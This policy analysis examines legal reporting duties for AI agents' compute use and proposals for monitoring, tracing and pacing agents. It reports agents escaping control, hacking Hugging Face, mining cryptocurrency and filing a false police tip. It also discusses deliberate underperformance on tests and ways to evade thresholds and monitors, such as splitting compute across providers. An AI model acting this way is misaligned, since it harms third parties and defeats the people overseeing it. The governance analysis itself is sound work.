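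On about 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. If the attack was a critical incident and OpenAI discovered it that day, California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August, and New York's would have been 23 July at the latest. Like New York, Illinois will use a 72-hour deadline based on reasonable belief.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file disclosure statements and renew them every two years. The statements must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and any other information required by a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They do not include figures on agent compute. The office also has the power to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, and it might be able to use this power to request those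 figures without a new statute.

Illinois became the first state to require independent yearly audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audits and the safety frameworks. The section on incident reports has no separate start date, so it appears to apply from 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

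Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors will check whether a company follows the rules on frameworks, public transparency reports and internal-use summaries. They must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including the full text of redacted documents. If a company stated in its framework that a person approves every large training job, an auditor could ask for the approval records. But the law does not require the auditor to total the compute that agents used, and if a company makes no promises about approvals in its framework, the auditor may have little to check.

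### Federal rules that never took effect

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have given it more information about who rents computing power. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rules would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report known cases of foreign persons training large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal carried out executive orders from 2021 and 2023, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

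President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Two months later, the customer-identification rule was still a proposal, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. A separate Commerce Department proposal from September 2024 would have required quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or had very large computing clusters. The Department had not finalised that proposal when Trump revoked the order it relied on.

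A third set of rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, covered exports of advanced chips and models. The Department published it in January 2025 and later planned to rescind parts of it. In March 2026, the Department withdrew a final rule that was apparently meant to rescind those parts, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). That withdrawal did not concern the customer-identification proposal.

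None of these measures would have tracked how much compute agents used. Under the identification rule, cloud companies would have known which foreign customer was responsible for an account, but not whether an agent or a person was placing the orders. The quarterly reports would have covered large training runs and cluster sizes, but not what agents did with the machines between runs.

### One agent on three clouds

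Suppose a logistics company does business in the EU and all three states. One of its agents, which uses a model from another company, rents eight accelerators from each of three cloud companies for 30 days. The agent uses them to run delivery simulations and train small forecasting models. It causes no harm, and nobody at the company approves the individual rentals.

At the effective speed used in the earlier examples, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the 24 accelerators would perform about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in the month. Renting them at $1.95 an hour each would cost about $34,000. Each cloud company would see about a third of each total.

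This would not trigger a reporting duty under any of the AI laws in the table, even after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Even if all of the month's compute went into one model, it would be 1/400 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The agent might instead fine-tune an existing open-weight model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. To exceed a third for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the agent would need more than 130 times the month's compute.

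The state laws would not apply to the logistics company because it has not trained a frontier model. To reach 10^26 FLOP in a month, the agent would need about 96,000 accelerators, all training a single model. The developer of the agent's underlying model would also have nothing to report, because no critical incident occurred. None of these laws requires a cloud company to report its customers' ordinary computing.

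If the agent in the example sorted job applications, the EU's logging duties could apply from December 2027, but the logistics company would keep the logs and would not have to send them to anyone. If the company were foreign, the proposed US rule would have required each American cloud company to verify this customer's identity. The cloud companies would still have had no training run to report, because the models were small.

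If the company were instead a large AI developer such as OpenAI, it would have to send California its usual summary of any risk assessments of internal use. The summary would mention the rentals only if the company had considered them in an assessment and thought them important enough to include.

Harm might not lead to a report either. Suppose the agent broke into a competitor's systems and caused $10 million in damage without injuring anyone. The damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk is $1 billion, so the model's developer might have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer. In the EU, it could count as a serious incident. The competitor might have to report the break-in under other laws on data breaches or cyberattacks, but it may not know that an agent was responsible.

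### What goes unreported

The three-cloud example involves several gaps in the reporting requirements. The next table lists the duty that comes closest to covering each kind of activity and what authorities would still not learn from it.

| Activity | Closest duty | What remains unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | Counts towards the EU threshold only if it produces training data | Tokens, machine time and the share used by agents |
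| Triggered compute | Training jobs count towards the total for the model they train | Who or what started each job; all jobs other than training |
| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments under the state laws | Number of agents, their permissions and their compute |
| Agents spread over several providers | Model developers report incidents involving their own models | Combined activity, and whether one agent uses several accounts |
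| Open-weight models | Developers of models above the thresholds report incidents they discover | Activity on private machines that the developer never hears about |
| Near misses | Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, under the state laws | Most escapes, diverted processors and runaway bills that cause no serious harm |

The training thresholds apply to all the compute used to train a model, wherever the machines are, so dividing the work among several clouds does not exempt a developer. But the developer calculates the total itself, and each cloud company can check only its own part. The cloud companies could combine their records, but none of these laws requires them to.

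The EU exempts some open-weight models from certain documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk therefore have the same duty to report serious incidents as developers of closed models, but are far less likely to discover them. The person who downloads a model and runs an agent on it may be the only one who knows what happened, but usually has no duty to report it under the rules for model developers.

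The near misses described in the previous section include the $6,531 cloud bill, the cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training and the false police tip. These would almost certainly not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, even if all the models involved had been above the threshold. Yet an authority that received reports of such cases could learn which safeguards fail before a failure causes serious harm. The laws' high harm thresholds keep the number of reports small, but they may leave an authority with none from which to judge whether the risk is growing.

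### Reasons for the limits

Training compute is a practical legal trigger because developers plan large training runs months ahead and can usually tell in advance whether the rules will apply. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know this in advance when it reviews the law's definitions each year, and to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. Inference compute is harder to use as a trigger because the amount an agent uses depends on decisions it makes during the run.

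Legislators also wanted to limit the burden on smaller companies. California's law states this aim, but adds that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts to recommend a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Amendments to the 2025 bill, SB 53, cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

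New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had similar concerns about the original RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the act would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The three states' laws let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead if the state accepts it. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In Illinois, a federal standard would also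 have to match the state's rules on risk assessments and audits.

The California Legislature found that publishing incident reports or internal-use assessments could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. For example, a report might describe a security flaw that the developer had not yet fixed. Companies also want to keep their compute figures secret from competitors.

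These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons not to tell the government. A regulator could receive figures on agent compute in confidence, as California already receives incident reports. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. The most promising things to report, in their view, are how AI companies divide their compute, compute's share of R&D spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI subverts oversight. Only the last has a close counterpart in the state laws.

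Extending the duty to inference records from every provider could expose details of customers' business or private lives, even if the government asked only for totals, because someone would have to classify the underlying requests. Small providers would also have to build logging systems that large ones already have. These objections apply less to the largest AI companies' internal use, where one company holds most of the records and the agents work for its own staff.

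### Investigations in place of routine reports

Authorities can also demand information from a particular company. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC acted under its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, rather than under a law on AI incidents.

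California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more than the handful of cases publicly known in any detail. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had reported any of the 80-plus incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, because those reports are confidential.

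Authorities can also conclude little from one number given in an isolated answer. Without the number of tests, the period they covered and a definition of losing control, nobody can calculate how often it happened or compare OpenAI with another company. Routine reporting rules could require companies to count incidents in the same way and to include the number of runs and machine-hours.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the alleged conduct as stonewalling. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but even if OpenAI had good legal grounds for withholding the rest, the state was still seeking basic information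 about the incidents four months after the attack.

The complaint also differs from the published timeline on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but in the timeline OpenAI's own alert came the day before it contacted Hugging Face. A one-day difference matters little under a 15-day deadline, but it could decide whether a company met a 72-hour one. The company's alert records would be the best evidence of when it knew enough to report.

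Investigators can obtain evidence that routine reports would leave out, such as internal messages and testimony under oath. They can also ask why a company let a test continue after a warning. But they usually need a reason to open an investigation, and the most visible incidents are most likely to provide one. The FTC's reported requests concerned incidents, safeguards and privacy, so even complete answers might not show how much compute the companies' agents used.

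## Governance proposals that rely on provider monitoring

Providers already hold many of the records that existing laws don't require them to report. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have proposed using such records to trace individual agents, inform governments and the public, or slow AI research.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes three measures for finding out who uses agents, where, how and for what. The first is an agent identifier, a label on an agent's output that shows the recipient that an agent took part and, in stricter versions, which agent. The label could be a short header on a request to another company's software. A rule could require it only for important requests, such as orders for more than a certain amount of computing. In the support-ticket example, the label would show the cloud company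 that an agent had ordered the training job.

An identifier can also point to an "agent card", a record of the agent's goals, permissions, tools, user and developer. The card can include whether a person or another agent started the agent, which would help connect subagents to their run. If people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier to find the card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

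The second measure is real-time monitoring. The company that runs the agent, or an outside service the agent uses, could use software to flag heavy compute use or a large number of subagents. The company could then pause the agent until the user confirmed the activity, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Such a pause might have stopped the DN42 agent at its first duplicate server. This works without storing the records, which matters to businesses with confidential data, but it can only catch problems that software can detect immediately.

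The third measure, activity logs, is meant for later investigation. The company that runs the agent would keep one set, and each outside service would keep its own. The logs could include how long the agent has run and how much compute it has used so far. Companies might have to keep them long after an agent stops, because harm can appear late and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory. An investigator would then need to combine the two agents' logs.

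These records would reveal a lot about people. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of someone's work, information about the agents is almost the same as information about that person, and governments or companies could abuse it. They propose limiting how many records each party can see and in how much detail. A researcher might get only totals, while an investigator could get named records after showing a compelling need or obtaining a third party's approval. These limits protect compute totals well, but they do not protect the conversations that a classifier may have to read to produce those totals.

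Identifiers could also concentrate power. If banks, shops and cloud companies accepted agents only from approved companies, users would have little choice but to use those companies, even if they kept excessive logs. Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards and free software that lets anyone add an identifier, with independent bodies to certify it. They base this on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Governments could also require identifiers only for risky services, or consider their use when deciding who is liable for harm. Chan and colleagues call for more research on all three measures before anyone adopts them widely.

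Alan Chan and co-authors developed the idea in two later papers. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed identifiers for individual running copies of a system, such as a single chat session, with information attached for anyone who deals with that copy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) included identifiers in a wider set of shared systems for attributing agents' actions, shaping their interactions and remedying harm. The markers that AWS attaches to some agents' requests are a narrow version of this, but another cloud company can't use them to recognise the same agent.

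### Cloud companies as intermediaries

A user can avoid the companies that serve agents by downloading a model and running it on rented machines. For these cases, Chan and colleagues would rely partly on cloud companies. If a cloud company noticed a large deployment and could tell it consisted of agents, it could ask the customer for proof of identifiers, monitoring or logs. The paper focuses on large deployments because many agents working for one user can multiply that user's impact, and because heavy use is easy to notice. Outside services could also refuse agents without identifiers, though an agent might get around this by using a website as a person would.

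*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) gives cloud companies a larger role. They would protect AI systems from theft and attack, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules, for example by refusing service. To verify customers' activity, they would check each customer's identity, classify the workload (such as training or inference) and account for the compute used.

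This scheme concentrates on frontier AI, where a single training run is hard to miss. If customers used 10^21 FLOP each, 100,000 of them would use as much compute as one training run of 10^26 FLOP, and cloud companies would have to check 100,000 identities instead of one. Hardware records might still separate training from inference, but an agent's inference looks much like a chatbot's. Compute accounting would still give a correct total for each account, but not for an agent with accounts at several companies. Enforcement would also affect more people. If cloud companies reviewed all 100,000 customers and wrongly suspended 1%, 1,000 customers would lose service.

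A few cloud companies dominate the market, so Chan and colleagues think that monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. One safeguard is to monitor only the largest customers, but this doesn't help when small workloads are the concern. Chan and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies give up sole custody of the logs and disclose governments' requests for data. These steps would make abuse harder, but companies would still collect the same information.

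### Confidential totals for governments

Governments could avoid much of this with the confidential reports recommended in Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper on R&D automation. AI companies would supply totals instead of records about customers. A government couldn't use the totals to stop a particular agent, but it could use them to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, and where to set legal thresholds.

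One recommended metric uses staff reports instead of logs. Whenever staff approved a major decision, such as launching a training run, the company would ask how much AI had influenced it. A few questions could therefore cover the largest jobs that agents propose, although staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

Publishing only industry-wide totals does little to keep each company's compute use confidential, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose three companies used 10, 6 and 4 units of agent-initiated compute, and the government published the total of 20. The first company could subtract its own figure and learn that its two competitors used 10 units between them. Publishing only the yearly percentage change would reveal less. Totals can also hide important changes. If the smallest company doubled its use, the total would rise by only 20%. A government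 would therefore need each company's figure, even if it published only the total.

### Monitoring after release

In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued that effective oversight of agents will require new systems for monitoring them after release. Tests before release can measure what a model can do, but not how much freedom people give it. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, but Claude Code's turns rarely lasted longer than 45 minutes. The first figure measures task difficulty and the second measures running time, so they aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic inferred that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle.

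If so, agents' compute use could rise sharply without any new model, because people trusted them more. Anthropic's staff may have been coming to trust Claude Code more. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

This kind of monitoring requires records of whole sessions, including approvals and interruptions. A provider can use them to change its product or to intervene when agents start doing riskier work. Anthropic thinks people don't need to approve every action as long as they can step in when it matters. One objection is that the provider profits from the activity it monitors. Embedded evaluators would partly address this conflict of interest, but each provider would still see only its own traffic.

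METR has tried to inform the public directly about the risk of losing control of AI, through a *Frontier Risk Report* covering February and March 2026. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, many companies have begun giving METR information for this report, such as how they divide their compute, whether they trained models to appear safer than they are, and what incidents they have had. METR doesn't need records of individual agents to use this information. Legislators and voters can draw on the report, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop an agent. AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no numerical estimates of risk, so nobody could compare its findings with a legal limit.

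### Slowing AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a US think tank, assessed their argument and found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but less understanding of how much this would speed up AI development or what risks it would bring. It still supported some preparatory action.

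In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done and as some banks do with supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei was partly motivated by the attack on Hugging Face, and fears that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

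In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI improving itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

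The records needed to verify a waiting period depend on its exceptions. If the company couldn't use the new model internally at all, an evaluator would need only the model, date and account for each call. If the company could still use it for safety tests, the evaluator would have to judge the purpose of each session, which is difficult because a safety test can look much like a capabilities experiment. It could also be difficult to trace a training job to the new model, because if that model wrote the code during a permitted session and an older model submitted the job, the job's record might list only the older model.

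*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the first essay. A slowdown that preserved companies' positions could therefore suit Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeal for a slowdown with METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before. That finding came before the 14-day wait, so it doesn't show whether the wait works.

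Binding rules would answer part of Karpf's objection. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposed federal framework, would require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. But those evaluators would still depend on the developers for access, and Anthropic would be helping to write the rules it has to follow.

AI Futures Project proposes that the government limit how companies divide their compute. Under one option, each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers' inference and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D. If nearly all of that was for capabilities, the minimums would cut OpenAI's capabilities compute by about 90%. A 100% minimum for outside inference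 would pause frontier training.

Auditors with extensive internal access would check these shares. They would need to know who each job was for, but not which agent started it. A company might try to get around the inference minimum by having an outside firm generate training data with its model, then buying that data. To prevent this, AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

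The minimum share of compute for safety research relies on companies publishing their results, because safety and capabilities research overlap. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor. However, requiring companies to publish everything might discourage safety experiments that use their best methods, since competitors would learn those methods. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum once the rules worked well.

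Another of its options resembles Amodei's waiting period but is much longer. A company would have to wait about nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI R&D, roughly 20 times as long as Anthropic's own wait. Auditors would have to decide whether each model's activity counted as AI R&D. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but it would drop exceptions for safety research if those exceptions made the rule too complicated or easy to game.

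Critics worry that limiting US companies would let China overtake the United States. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. It thinks the United States could slow down for a while, then speed up again if it were about to lose its lead. A government could also abuse its power over companies. Minimum compute shares are harder to abuse than limits based on assessors' judgment of risk, because the same percentages apply to every company and violations are easier to prove.

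### Which proposals need agent-level data

Agent-level data links steps to a particular agent or session. Proposals to act on individual agents or restrict how companies use agents require this data.

| Proposal | Main records | Agent-level data | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, live monitoring and logs | Labels on requests, tool calls, compute used so far | Needed | Refuse, pause or trace an agent |
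| Cloud companies as intermediaries | Customer identity, type of workload, compute used | Needed for small agent workloads, but not for large training runs | Demand safeguards or end service |
| Confidential totals | Each company's compute by activity | Needed only to separate agents' compute from people's | Change reporting rules or thresholds |
| Monitoring after release | Whole sessions, approvals, interruptions | Needed | Change the product or intervene |
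| Public risk reports | Companies' answers, compute shares, incidents | Not needed | Inform voters and legislators |
| Waiting periods for new models | Model, date and purpose of internal use | Needed unless the rule bans all internal use | Keep a model out of AI R&D |
| Minimum compute shares | Customer and purpose of each job | Needed only to find disguised research | Penalise a company or change the shares |

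### Testing a simple reporting threshold

Suppose a law required providers to report any customer whose agents use more than 10^21 FLOP in a month. A customer would reach that threshold by generating 5 billion tokens with the model from the earlier examples, which has 100 billion active parameters. That is about a month's output from 33 very active agents, and would cost $75,000 at $15 per million tokens. But a single accelerator, rented for about $1,400 and run for 30 days at the effective speed used earlier, would also exceed the threshold. The rule would therefore cover many ordinary customers. It could also miss a serious incident, since the attack on Hugging Face was roughly estimated to have used only 7 × 10^20 FLOP.

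An agent spread over several providers could exceed the threshold without anyone reporting it. If it used 4 × 10^20 FLOP at each of four providers, its total would be 1.6 × 10^21, or 60% above the threshold, but each provider would see only 40% of the threshold. The operator might have an innocent reason for this, since companies often use several providers to get better prices or protect against failures.

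The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. If a customer uses more than 10^21 FLOP in total across no more than four providers, at least one provider must see more than 2.5 × 10^20. With a threshold at that level, all four providers in the example would file a report. But providers would also file many other reports. Suppose 10,000 customers exceed 10^21 FLOP, halving the threshold doubles the number above it, and nearly all customers use one provider. Providers would then report about 40,000 customers, three-quarters of them below the original threshold. The authority also might not realise that the four separate reports of 4 × 10^20 FLOP concerned the same agent.

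With pooled reports, the authority would combine each customer's use across providers. Chan and colleagues describe a precedent in the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine data from different accounts and brokers. For agents, providers would have to report customers well below the real threshold, or the authority would have nothing to combine. Under the same assumptions, reporting everyone above 10^20 FLOP would give the authority data on about 100,000 customers, nine in ten of them below the real threshold.

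Pooling could also create false links between customers and count the same compute more than once. The 100,000 records form about 5 billion pairs, so software that wrongly matched one pair in 10 million would create 500 false links. If the operator of an agent product, the model's host and a reseller all reported the same 4 × 10^20 FLOP, the authority would record 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP and investigate a customer who was far below the threshold.

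With shared identifiers, the agent would give all four providers the same code, and they would report its compute under that code. The authority could add up the amounts without knowing the customer's name, and ask for the name only if the total exceeded 10^21 FLOP. But the operator could get a different code for each provider, and free automatic certificates would make this easy. Tying every code to a verified person or company would make this harder, but someone would then have to keep a register of who holds each code. Subagents would need codes linked to the agent that started them, or a large run could look like hundreds of small ones.

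| Remedy | Four-provider agent | Privacy | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Four reports, possibly never combined | Authority learns about many small customers | Many customers below the original threshold | More customers open to investigation |
| Pooled reports | Authority sees the total if it matches the accounts | One authority holds names and usage from all providers | Wrong matches and double counting | Authority gains a view of the whole market |
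| Shared identifiers | Authority sees the total if the agent uses one code | Names can stay hidden, but usage patterns are visible | Few if codes are reliable | Certifying body can shut users out |

Pooled reports are the most dependable remedy for the agent in the example because they don't rely on the operator to use a single code. They would be easier to accept if providers replaced verified names with codes before reporting, and if an independent body had to approve each request for a name. The authority would still learn nothing about agents on private machines.

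### Gaming and the choice of a trigger

A threshold gives people a reason to change how they record their work. As in the support-ticket example, a single recorded approval can remove nearly all of a run's compute from a count of unapproved steps. A company could therefore make its agents look much less autonomous by adding approval buttons that staff press without reading what they are approving.

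Companies might also make their models underperform on tests of AI R&D ability to avoid stricter limits. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on AI R&D tasks, which might reveal the hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

Even honestly reported figures are hard to act on without an agreed limit. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of the R&D metrics would indicate excessive risk, and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its figures would trigger limits. They cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk. Researchers nevertheless doubted that anyone could define effective limits. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself.

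The numbers in the pacing proposals depend heavily on assumptions. AI Futures Project, for example, suggests that each company's activities should carry less than a 1% existential risk per month. It bases this limit on a hypothetical 18-month period of rapid progress, in which regulation keeps the chance of an irreversible AI takeover to around 40%. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1% risk in each gives a combined risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. If the period lasted twice as long, the monthly limit would have to be about half as high to keep the same total risk. AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1% is enormous compared with aviation, where US regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

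A threshold that only starts an inquiry needs less justification than one that stops research. An authority could base the threshold on how many cases it can examine. If it could examine 100 customers a month, the earlier assumptions would put the threshold at 10^23 FLOP, more than 100 times the estimate for the Hugging Face attack. The authority could reserve some inquiries for randomly chosen smaller customers, but it would still find rare cases only by chance.

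Bodkin and colleagues propose pausing work based on comprehension audits rather than a compute figure. A team that failed to explain its work adequately would have to pause it, along with any release that depends on it, until the team fixed the problem. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. If 10% of projects would fail, the pilot would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Compute records could help auditors choose which projects to examine, starting with those where agents used the most machine time.
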